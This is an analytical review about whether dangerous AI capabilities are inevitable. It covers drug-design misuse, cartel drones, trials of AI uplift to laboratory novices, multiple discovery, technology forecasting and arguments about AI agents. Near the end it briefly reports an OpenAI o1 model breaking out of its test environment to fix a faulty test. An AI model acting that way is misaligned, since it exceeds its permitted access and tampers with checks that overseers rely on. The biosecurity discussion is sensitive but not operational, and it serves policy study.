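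Integration took almost no work here, and neither did obtaining the data, because researchers had already collected it to keep medicines safe. The toxicity filter was a safety component, but it also made the misuse possible. Making the filter more accurate would protect patients better, but it would also make the filter better at finding poisons when reversed.

But nobody made or tested any of these molecules. The known weapons on the list suggest the search could find real poisons, though chemists already knew about those. The new structures might be harmless, unstable or impossible to make. The review concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-design system, not that these molecules were toxic.

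Anyone who wanted a weapon would still have to choose a molecule that a chemist could make, obtain the ingredients, and produce it without being poisoned or caught. The AI system had shortened only the search for molecules, which someone satisfied with a known poison would not need.

### Armed drones and robots

Autonomous weapons also take much of their technology from civilian products. Image recognition improved because companies wanted to sort photographs and help cars detect the road, and small aircraft became cheap and stable because hobbyists and filmmakers bought them. A weapons developer still has to add the weapon, aerial images of military targets, and software that keeps working when an enemy jams radio signals, and then test everything together. Civilian companies have little reason to do this work, so a military or a well-funded armed group usually has to pay for it.

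Armed groups can quickly adopt a cheap component, such as drones. Kempkey and colleagues cite figures showing that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. These figures measure the use of drones, not of autonomy. Kempkey and colleagues judge that what has passed from war zones to such groups so far is "human skill, not AI knowledge".

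In July 2025, *Defense News* reported that Ukrainian investigators were looking into whether people linked to Latin American cartels had joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones. If they had, they thought the skill was worth going to a war to learn, even though anyone can buy a drone. The growth in attacks came before these reports, so training in Ukraine probably does not explain it.

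Better AI navigation and vision could replace some of a pilot's skill, which would help a group with no trained pilots more than an army that has thousands. These advances would help less with tactics and getting past an enemy's defenses, skills that fighters learn from experience.

General language models can also direct robots. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes Coscientist, a system that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to design chemical reactions and run them on automated laboratory equipment. Another system, BioMARS, combines a two-armed robot with language models and models that interpret images. It grew cells about as well as people do by hand.

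The language models in these systems required little work beyond general progress in AI, but someone still had to build the robots and connect them to the models. A laboratory bench is also a much easier place for a robot to work than a battlefield, where the ground is uneven and people may be trying to destroy the robot.

### Novices in a laboratory

Biology is the clearest example of how much work can remain after AI has provided the knowledge. Chan and colleagues describe a progression of separate achievements, from predicting what a protein does, to designing a working protein, writing a whole genome, making a living organism, and then making one with hazardous properties. AI has helped researchers design complete viruses that infect bacteria, but no published study has reported a new human pathogen that was designed with AI and confirmed in the laboratory.

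AI helps much more with computer work than with laboratory work. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was unclear whether a beginner could turn such answers into working experiments.

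Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Each person could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Participants received safety training but no instruction in technique, and they had to work out which of the available materials to use.

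The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that is not known to cause disease. Together they modeled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many participants would complete all three tasks, before the results were known. The forecasters included virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions.

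| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only five people in the internet group and four in the AI group succeeded, so the trial could not measure the effect precisely. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

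In the AI group, 68.8 percent of people grew the cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, though the difference could be due to chance. People in the AI group also tended to get further before they failed. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect in 2025, but not against a moderate one.

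Participants had some trouble getting useful help from the models. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, but those who did, or who used the models more, were no more likely to grow the cells successfully. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from a written description.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

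Many readers took the result as evidence that hands-on skill protects against misuse. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later study of the participants' notebooks and AI conversations, gives a different explanation for many of the failures. In the DNA task it examined, participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable method for joining them, which can be done entirely on a computer.

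The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right pieces. Many of them had requested several others as well, and then used the wrong ones. The new study sorted all 77 people by what they did in their last attempt:

| Outcome of the DNA task in the AI group | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
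| Had a workable plan but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

More people failed with a bad plan than with a good one. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41 percent) succeeded. At that rate, about 25 of the 60 people who requested materials would have succeeded if all of them had started with a workable plan. That estimate is probably too high, because people who found a workable plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

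Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial could therefore find a larger benefit even if beginners' manual skills are no better. But 17 people failed despite having a workable plan, so better planning advice alone would not have been enough for everyone.

### How much does tacit knowledge protect?

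Tacit knowledge is skill or judgment that is hard to write down or teach because it comes from experience. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) describes several kinds, including judgment that experts could explain but usually don't, muscle memory, and knowledge spread across a team whose members each know a different part.

*Beyond the Desk* (2026) gives examples from interviews with working scientists. One recalls that colleagues considered using AI to place tiny, fragile lab-grown tissues called organoids under a microscope, but decided that a person would do it more efficiently and reliably. Another found AI useful for planning small parts of an experiment but not the whole, because that required knowing how the stations in that laboratory fitted together.

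Jia and colleagues argue that people overestimate this barrier by treating all such knowledge as equally hard to get. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to follow a whole procedure reliably and years to learn to diagnose an undocumented failure. In their view, the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills.

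The trial partly supports them. Researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because it requires sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without AI or a teacher. Far more people failed the DNA task, which begins with a problem on a computer.

The same trial also suggests that basic skills are not enough for most beginners. Participants had up to 156 hours each in a well-stocked laboratory, but 94 percent failed to complete the three tasks. Someone working in secret would also have to acquire the materials, set up the laboratory and join the tasks into one continuous procedure. Jia and colleagues also cite the 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022 as a sign of how common laboratory skills are. Those students had teachers, so the figure is better evidence of how many people could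 already do such work than of how easily a beginner could learn it alone.

### Does the remaining work always shrink to nothing?

Someone who believes every dangerous use is inevitable could reply that these obstacles are temporary. That reply is fairly convincing for integration. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* notes that general AI agents can increasingly run specialized biological design software by themselves, which used to require an expert. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether such agents can recreate a biology tool whose developers published only part of its design. AISI expects them to get better at this. If they do, withholding a dangerous tool's code will give less protection.

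Specialized data is harder to replace. An agent may be able to connect two programs in an afternoon, but it can't look up the result of an experiment that nobody has done or published. Because this data is scarce, developers can also filter it out of a model's training set. Better models may predict more of the missing results, but someone still has to run physical experiments to check predictions about a new virus or molecule.

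Automated laboratories could eventually reduce the need for hands-on skill. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which a liquid-handling robot correctly assembled DNA using programs written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a more ambitious system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Its AI agents turn a plain-language request into an experiment and operate the instruments that carry it out.

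People still built and configured the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, refilled supplies and dealt with several equipment failures. The demonstrations used DNA and similar molecules, not cells or animals. As Turner points out, the system depends on human expertise even when the person requesting the experiment has none.

So the user's share of the remaining work can become very small, but the work doesn't disappear. In AutoDNA, it moved from the person who wants the experiment to the people who run the laboratory, who can refuse a request. To avoid a refusal, someone would need their own laboratory and would have to do most of the work that the automation was supposed to save.

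Forecasters expect AI's help with laboratory work to improve slowly. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, forecasters who had learned the result of the novice trial gave a median forecast that 7 percent of an AI-assisted group would complete the core tasks in a repeat with 2026 models, and 11 percent in 2030. These forecasts may be too low because they came before the evidence that bad advice had caused many of the failures. The forecasters may also have overcorrected after greatly overestimating AI's help the first time.

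A dangerous use can also become likely once the remaining work is small enough for some group to manage, even if much is left to do. Chan and colleagues suggest that lone actors mainly gain information from AI and still lack the skill to use it, while an organized group can pool its members' skills and equipment. A state with its own specialists and laboratories may gain proportionally less from AI, but even a modest improvement could have greater consequences.

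## What do the history of invention and technology forecasting show?

Even when a dangerous use needs little further work, somebody has to do that work. People who think the capability is inevitable argue that if one developer or government decides not to, somebody else will. Their classic evidence comes from the history of invention, where people have often arrived at the same idea independently.

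Scholars use the term "multiple discovery" when people independently make the same discovery or invention. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025), an article in the newsletter Construction Physics, gives the telephone and stainless steel as examples. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent in February 1876, only hours before his rival Elisha Gray, and seven men in four countries independently discovered stainless steel. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 cases of multiple discovery in 1922, and Robert Merton found 261 in 1961. Merton also noted that the idea was itself a multiple discovery, because writers had repeatedly described it since at least the early nineteenth century.

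If Bell had never worked on the telephone, Gray or someone else would probably have invented it soon afterwards. The AI company Mechanize applies the same reasoning to AI. But a list of discoveries that several people made independently doesn't show how common such discoveries are, however long the list is, because it leaves out everything that only one person discovered.

### How often do people make the same discovery?

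Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews attempts to measure how often this happens. A 1966 survey asked 1,947 mathematicians and scientists whether anyone else had published their results first. Sixty-three percent said this had happened at least once in their career, but only 1.2 percent said it had already happened on their current project. If respondents were on average halfway through their projects, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5 percent.

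A more recent study used a database in which biologists deposit the structures of proteins, usually before they publish. The deposits show that for 2.9 percent of proteins, two teams were working on the same problem without knowing it. From these and similar results, Clancy estimates a rate of 2 to 3 percent for scientific papers.

Patents give a much lower figure. Until 2013, American law favored the first person to invent something over the first to apply for a patent, so the patent office had to rule on disputes between applicants who claimed the same invention. It made 1,329 such rulings between 1998 and 2014, compared with roughly 6.3 million successful applications, a rate of about 0.02 percent.

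These rates describe discoveries made at about the same time, but inevitability depends on whether somebody would eventually make a discovery that the first person had abandoned. Clancy estimates this by assuming that a project takes a year, which turns the risk that someone else finishes first into a yearly chance of rediscovery. If that chance is a constant *r*, the chance that nobody makes the discovery in *T* years is (1 − *r*)^*T*.

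| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Chance that nobody makes the discovery in 20 years | Time until rediscovery is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | About 690 years |
| 2% | 67% | 34 years |
| 3% | 54% | 23 years |
| 10% | 12% | 7 years |

If the chance of rediscovery is 2 to 3 percent a year, an abandoned idea would probably go two decades without being rediscovered. If projects take two years instead of one, the chance of no rediscovery over those two decades rises to between 74 and 82 percent. The yearly chance could also rise as researchers fill in the surrounding knowledge, or fall as they move on to other subjects.

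Wars and political rivalries provide a rough check, because they have sometimes separated researchers for years. During the First World War, the share of scientists' citations that went to papers from the other side fell by 85 percent, and the two sides' research topics drifted further apart each year. Decades of Cold War separation left some Soviet mathematics unknown in the United States. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he learned that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on others like it.

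Clancy is less sure how much this mattered overall. American mathematicians published about as many papers after the Soviet work became available as before, and other researchers cited their papers about as often. The most important ideas may have crossed the border anyway, or mathematicians on both sides may have found them independently.

### Why important ideas have more discoverers

Potter got a far higher rate by looking only at famous inventions. He took about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and searched for rivals to each inventor. For 105 of them, or 55 percent, he found more than one plausibly independent effort. For 72, or 38 percent, at least two efforts succeeded or nearly did. The rate was roughly the same throughout the period and across electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions.

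Potter counted rivals generously. He included Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent for a kind of transistor, although Lilienfeld almost certainly couldn't have built one with the materials of his time. Potter also included failed attempts if they used an approach that could have worked. But he tried to exclude copying. Thomas Hancock, for example, apparently began work on vulcanized rubber only after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's.

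Part of the difference from the 2 to 3 percent figure comes from how much time is allowed between discoveries. Lilienfeld was 22 years ahead of Bell Labs, whereas the studies of scientific papers count only near-simultaneous work. Importance probably explains more of the difference, because more people work on a problem when they expect the answer to be valuable. In the protein studies, researchers used information available in advance to predict how often other scientists would cite each structure. Proteins with the highest predicted citations attracted far more teams, and the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

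More teams make rediscovery much more likely. If one team has a 2 percent chance of making a discovery each year, five independent teams have almost a 10 percent chance between them. Over 20 years, the chance that nobody succeeds is about 67 percent with one team and 13 percent with five.

Clancy concludes that the most important ideas have plenty of potential discoverers, but their details don't. Steam turbines fit this description. Carl Gustaf Patrik de Laval invented one in 1882, and Charles Parsons invented a different type in 1884. Without Parsons, the world would still have had steam turbines, but perhaps not the type he invented.

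Ideas that look important only in hindsight are more fragile, because few people work on them beforehand. Potter's list includes some of these, such as electrical induction, and the overall rate is still high. He calls this weak evidence because he did not calculate separate rates for inventions that people recognized as important in advance and for the rest.

Both sets of figures also have selection problems. Potter's list includes only inventions that somebody eventually made, so it can't show how often many people want something that nobody manages to build. Historians have also searched harder for the rivals of famous inventors. The figures for papers and patents miss people who could have made a discovery but read about it first and never tried. On the other hand, two teams working on closely related proteins may not have had the same idea.

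### Dangerous capabilities with obvious value

It was easy to see that a model that finds software flaws would be valuable. Attackers and defenders both wanted one, and several companies were building models that could become one. The chance that a second developer reaches the same capability in a given year is therefore probably well above 10 percent. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated network attack within weeks of Mythos Preview. If one developer had held back, the capability would probably have arrived only a little later.

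By contrast, if researchers decided not to publish a detail whose importance few people recognize, such as an unexpected laboratory result about how a virus spreads, decades might pass before anyone else found it. But the historical rates come from human researchers, whose time is expensive. If AI systems can cheaply try thousands of neglected ideas, obscure discoveries may have many more potential discoverers.

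Most of the rivals in these histories were trying to solve the same problem. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle both set out to build a jet engine, and neither got one as a by-product of making better propellers. Multiple discovery is therefore mainly evidence that incentives can make a capability inevitable. It is weak evidence about whether a capability will appear in a model whose developers never wanted it. The closest historical parallel to that case may be an accidental discovery such as X-rays. Potter put discoveries of physical phenomena in a mixed category and found about the same rate of multiple discovery there as in other categories, but the sample was small.

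### Extrapolating from past progress

We can't tell from the existence of rivals when a capability will arrive. To estimate dates, forecasters often assume that recent progress will continue at the same rate. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested how well this assumption predicts the cost of technologies such as transistors, solar panels and industrial chemicals.

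They used the logarithm of cost because it follows a straight line when cost falls by the same percentage every year. In their model, the logarithm changes each year by an average amount μ plus a random shock. If *y* is the current logarithm, the forecast for τ years ahead is *y* + μτ, with μ estimated from the last *m* years of data.

The forecast can go wrong because random shocks accumulate, since an unusually bad year raises the starting point for every later year. The estimate of μ may also be wrong, and that error grows the further ahead the forecast goes. In the simplest version of the model, a forecast τ years ahead based on *m* years of data has an expected squared error proportional to τ + τ²/*m*. With five years of data, this is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 100 for a forecast twenty years ahead. Taking square roots, the typical error is about nine times larger at twenty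 years than at one. With 16 years of data, it would be about 6.5 times larger.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by pretending to be at various dates in the past and making more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies. The errors grew with time roughly as the formula predicts, but were larger than in the simplest version because good and bad years tend to cluster.

Solar panels show how wide the ranges are, even when the direction of the price is fairly certain. Their price had fallen by about 10 percent a year since 1980 and was 82 cents per watt of capacity in 2013. Adjusted for runs of good and bad years, the formula gives a central forecast of about 15 cents for 2030, with a 95 percent range from about 2 cents to $1.18. Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5 percent chance that the price would not fall at all by 2030.

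Technologies that improved quickly were less predictable. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half per year on average, but on a logarithmic scale its yearly changes varied more than five times as much as those in the cost of solar panels. If AI follows the same pattern, its rapid progress is a reason for wider forecast ranges.

The test also makes extrapolation look somewhat better than it would be in practice. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole period, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. All the forecasts were also about the cost of things that already existed. A smooth fall in the price of solar panels doesn't help predict when someone will invent a different kind of panel, and a dangerous capability may be more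 like the new invention.

### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers are now known. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 percent chance, and AI experts 8.6 percent. Both groups also underestimated AI's scores on three other tests.

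The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not generally too cautious about new technology. Superforecasters' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts' was $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple program that continued the existing trend. The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that this was partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

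Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored more recent forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

| What forecasters predicted | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
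| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics (median AI researcher) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

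Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a speed-up that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress followed the faster trend. He also misread low scores. A rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test looks tiny, but on a logarithmic scale it is as big as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

Anyone who extrapolates therefore has to decide which trend to use. Forecasters also tend to ask about well-known benchmarks, which AI companies compete to do well on, so deliberate effort may partly explain faster progress on them than forecasters expected.

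Forecasts of AI's effects have been more accurate than forecasts of its abilities. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in economic output or employment by now, and he judges that they were right. People can expect a capability years later than it arrives and still be roughly right about how much it has changed the world so far.

### Two opposite errors in biology

For its 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to predict when AI would reach various levels of biological ability. Most participants thought AI would first match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments after 2030. The institute and the research group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already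 done so by April 2025.

The capability the experts were predicting already existed or was only months away. They knew the biology, but probably not how fast the models were improving. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, they expected most of the other capabilities on the list between 2030 and 2040, but at least one of those had probably arrived too.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake when they overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory. The same broad improvement in AI produced one result years earlier than experts expected, but it helped these beginners much less than expected.

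Experts may also have overestimated how directly the test measured danger. In the 2025 study, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the virologists. But when Parry and colleagues later asked a different group about the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028, the median was again 0.3 percent, even though AI had by then passed the test. The median fell to 0.2 percent after the group learned how the beginners had done. These estimates don't establish the actual risk, but the later group evidently did not treat the test result as a fivefold increase in danger.

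### Are broad trends easier to predict than particular capabilities?

Broad trends should be easier to predict, because averaging over many tasks smooths out surprises on any one of them. The record only partly supports this. Forecasts of how long a task AI could complete were months too slow, while the median researcher's date for solving a major mathematical problem was off by almost three decades. But a broad trend sped up in 2024, and most forecasters did not know whether to trust the change.

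Even if forecasters knew a trend exactly, they couldn't be sure when a particular capability would arrive, because nobody knows in advance how much general ability it requires. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If that rate continues, and one expert thinks a certain attack requires a model that can do 10-hour tasks while another thinks it requires one that can do 160-hour tasks, their predicted dates will be four doublings, or about 19 months, apart even though they agree about the trend.

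Sudden jumps in success on tasks with many steps also make it harder to predict when a capability will arrive. The timing is even less certain when a capability needs something outside the trend, such as secret data or hands-on skill. Extrapolation is therefore more useful for warning that a group of related capabilities is coming than for predicting the year a particular one will arrive.

### Steady progress that people had to pay for

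The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) that missile accuracy was not a natural or inevitable result of technological change. Between 1945 and the end of the Cold War, each new generation of long-range nuclear missiles landed closer to its target than the last. A forecaster could have extended this trend to predict the next generation's accuracy fairly well, and such a reliable trend can make progress look automatic.

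His evidence included many interviews with people who built the guidance systems or decided which ones to use. The US Air Force wanted to hit military targets, which requires accuracy, so it paid Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at MIT to improve it. The Navy meant its submarine-launched missiles to threaten cities, which are hard to miss, and it opposed making them more accurate. The designers could also choose among several technologies, including radio signals, sightings of stars and various kinds of gyroscope. Forceful personalities such as Draper often settled the choice.

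MacKenzie called the steady progress a "self-fulfilling prophecy". People expected accuracy to improve, so they funded laboratories and trained engineers to improve it. Each improvement confirmed the expectation and justified more funding. The trend was real and predictable, but it lasted because organizations kept working on it.

Dietrich Schroeer accepted much of this in a 1994 review for the American Physical Society but drew a different lesson. He argued that if engineers could reach high accuracy by several routes, blocking one would not have removed the pressure to take another. The Navy's missiles also became more accurate despite the Navy's opposition. As their range increased, they needed better guidance just to land as close to the target as before, since an error in direction causes a larger miss over a longer distance. In his view, accuracy was not inevitable, but an attractive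 technology is hard to resist, and stopping it requires active restraints such as arms control.

The history of missile guidance fits both accounts. Some of the Navy's progress in guidance was a side effect of wanting longer range, while the Air Force pursued better guidance as a goal in itself. A graph of missile accuracy over time would look much the same in either case.

Studies of production costs have the same problem. Some forecasters predict a product's cost from the passage of time, and others from the total amount produced so far. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two methods and finds that they mostly err in the same direction and by similar amounts. A method's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether costs fall as time passes or because people keep making the product.

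It can also be hard to tell afterwards whether a choice existed. MacKenzie observes in *Knowing Machines*, a later essay collection, that the easiest way to defend a design decision is to call it "technically necessary", so people have an interest in hiding the alternatives. Engineers can also become so used to one way of working that they stop noticing others. An AI developer who calls a dangerous skill an unavoidable result of progress may be right, but would have a reason to say so even if the skill were avoidable.

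The steady rise in models' hacking ability therefore doesn't show whether the skill is a by-product of better coding or the result of added security training. One way to find out is to check whether a skill that few customers pay for improves anyway. Avoiding detection is close to such a skill, and it stayed flat in Irregular's tests of OpenAI models. MacKenzie's account would predict that result, though the skill may also have stayed flat because it has less in common with ordinary programming.

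## If a capability must be aimed at, will someone always aim at it?

American missiles became more accurate partly because the Air Force kept paying for better guidance. A dangerous AI capability that takes deliberate work also needs funding, and some people in the AI industry are sure that somebody will always provide it.

### The argument that the future is already decided

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that people will inevitably build autonomous AI agents that replace human workers. The three run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. Their argument has four steps:

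- Technologies appear soon after their prerequisites do.
- People can give up a technology if it has a good substitute or pays off slowly, but not if it offers large, quick advantages that nothing else provides.
- AI that fully replaces workers will offer such advantages to the companies and countries that use it.
- Somebody will therefore build it, and everyone else can only choose whether to help or wait.

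Barnett and colleagues argue that inventions quickly follow their prerequisites. They cite inventions that several people arrived at independently, such as the telephone, and point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish independently developed irrigation, currency and professional armies. As a more recent example, they estimate from the chipmaker NVIDIA's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020. OpenAI trained it in 2022.

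But some inventions arrived long after people could have made them. *Technocalvinism*, Drago's reply to the essay, notes that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts. People wove cloth for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria. Bacterial infections were killing hundreds of thousands of people a year in the United States alone, but nobody seriously tried to turn the mold into a drug until 1939.

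Barnett and colleagues argue that countries can restrain a technology when they have substitutes for it. Countries could limit nuclear power because they had coal, gas and hydroelectricity. Nothing could replace nuclear weapons, so several countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. Similarly, Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s.

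Drago objects that the essay narrows its claim partway through. It first claims that technologies in general emerge almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, but later claims only that those with quick, overwhelming advantages are unstoppable. He also considers the argument unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that any technology people gave up must not have had decisive advantages. They could avoid this problem by estimating a technology's advantages before anyone knows whether people will adopt it.

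The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize. Drago thinks the company needs talented people to believe that refusing would make no difference. He has a commercial interest too. He co-founded Workshop Labs and wants AI companies to build systems that assist workers instead of replacing them. Neither side's interest shows that its argument is wrong. Recruiting is also consistent with believing that automation is inevitable, since Barnett and colleagues say people can still speed it up.

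### Why tools might become agents

An AI tool gives a person information or advice, and the person decides what to do. An AI agent chooses and carries out actions itself. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen gives two reasons to expect agents to replace tools.

One reason is that people are slow. Suppose a job takes two hours, one for the AI system to do the work and one for a person to check and approve it. Removing the person makes the job twice as fast. If the AI system becomes 10 times faster, its part takes 6 minutes, and removing the person makes the job 11 times faster. If it becomes 100 times faster, removing the person makes the job 101 times faster. The faster the AI system gets, the more a company gains by dropping the human check, even if some quality is lost.

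Branwen's example is a form of chess in which people and computers play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, teams increasingly lost because the human made mistakes, and people now mainly help prepare the opening moves.

Branwen's other reason is that acting helps a system learn. A medical trial that can stop as soon as the result is clear often needs far fewer patients than one of fixed size, and an AI system that chooses its own training examples can learn more from less data. This supports only a mild kind of agency, though, because a system can choose its next training example without being able to spend money or control a drone. Branwen concedes that laws and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

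Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers systems that make and carry out plans and understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from power. His main reason for expecting people to build such systems is their usefulness. Selling a product, running an experiment and winning a war all involve choosing actions by their likely results, so people who want to automate such work have a reason to want systems that can plan.

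Developers may also build planners for tasks that don't need them, if training one general planner and adapting it is easier than automating tasks one at a time. Carlsmith compares this to a market where people want tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, so the tables end up flammable even though nobody wanted them to be. Finally, planning could arise as a by-product of training a system for something else, such as predicting text. *Aren’t AIs just tools?* mentions an OpenAI model, o1, that broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test.

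If planning arises as a by-product of general progress, agents are inevitable even if nobody aims for them. But if developers build agents because they are useful, only that incentive makes them inevitable, and a good enough alternative could change the outcome. Carlsmith writes that he would find it a substantial comfort if planners turned out not to be uniquely useful. He also warns against assuming that AI must do a task the way people do. Self-driving cars, for example, work with much less understanding of their surroundings than one might have expected.

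### Could something else do the same work?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that highly capable AI could consist of many separate services, each with a limited task such as translation or engineering design. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually do almost anything a general agent could. Drexler argued that general agents would offer no compelling extra value, and that competition would give people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI.

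He has turned out to be partly wrong, because AI companies now build and sell general agents. But people still set most of the goals, which is closer to what he expected.

Services can also combine to form an agent. Carlsmith imagines a company that replaces its chief executive with several systems. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would find the plans legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. None of the systems pursues higher earnings by itself, but together they plan how to raise them. Drexler acknowledged that advanced services could make dangerous agents easier to build.

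Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, suggest another alternative, Scientist AI, which they would train to understand the world rather than to achieve goals in it. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with estimated probabilities. Scientists could use it to design experiments, and developers could use it to estimate how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm, then block the action if the risk was too high.

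By Barnett and colleagues' reasoning, people could give up some agents if such a system worked well, because they would have a good substitute. It would be a better substitute for some purposes than for others. A drug company might be satisfied with accurate predictions about molecules, but a company that wants its invoices paid needs more than the probability that a given payment is correct.

Turning either alternative into an agent might also take little work. Someone could repeatedly ask a question-answering system which action would best achieve a goal, and write software to carry out its answers. Early users did something similar with ChatGPT. *Artificial Intelligence*, by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, describes Auto-GPT, which gave the chatbot internet access and other abilities so that it could pursue goals. So a developer who declines to build agents can't stop people with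 access to a capable enough model from building them.

### Valuable technologies that people held back

The research group AI Impacts looked for cases in which people had strong incentives to pursue a technology but held back. The first three rows of the table below use its estimates from *Incentivized technologies not pursued* and *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. The other three rows add cases that often come up in arguments about restraint.

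| Technology | Value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to cool the planet | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition from climate scientists and activists, even to small experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to tens of billions of dollars and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Public opposition, bans and expensive safety rules |
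| Human challenge trials of COVID-19 vaccines | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives | Medical ethics and the boards that enforce it |
| Human cloning | No good estimate | Laws and ethical objections |
| Nuclear weapons | No good estimate | Treaties, cost and domestic politics, in most countries that considered them |
| Soviet biological weapons | None, because the program continued | A 1972 treaty, which the Soviet Union secretly broke |

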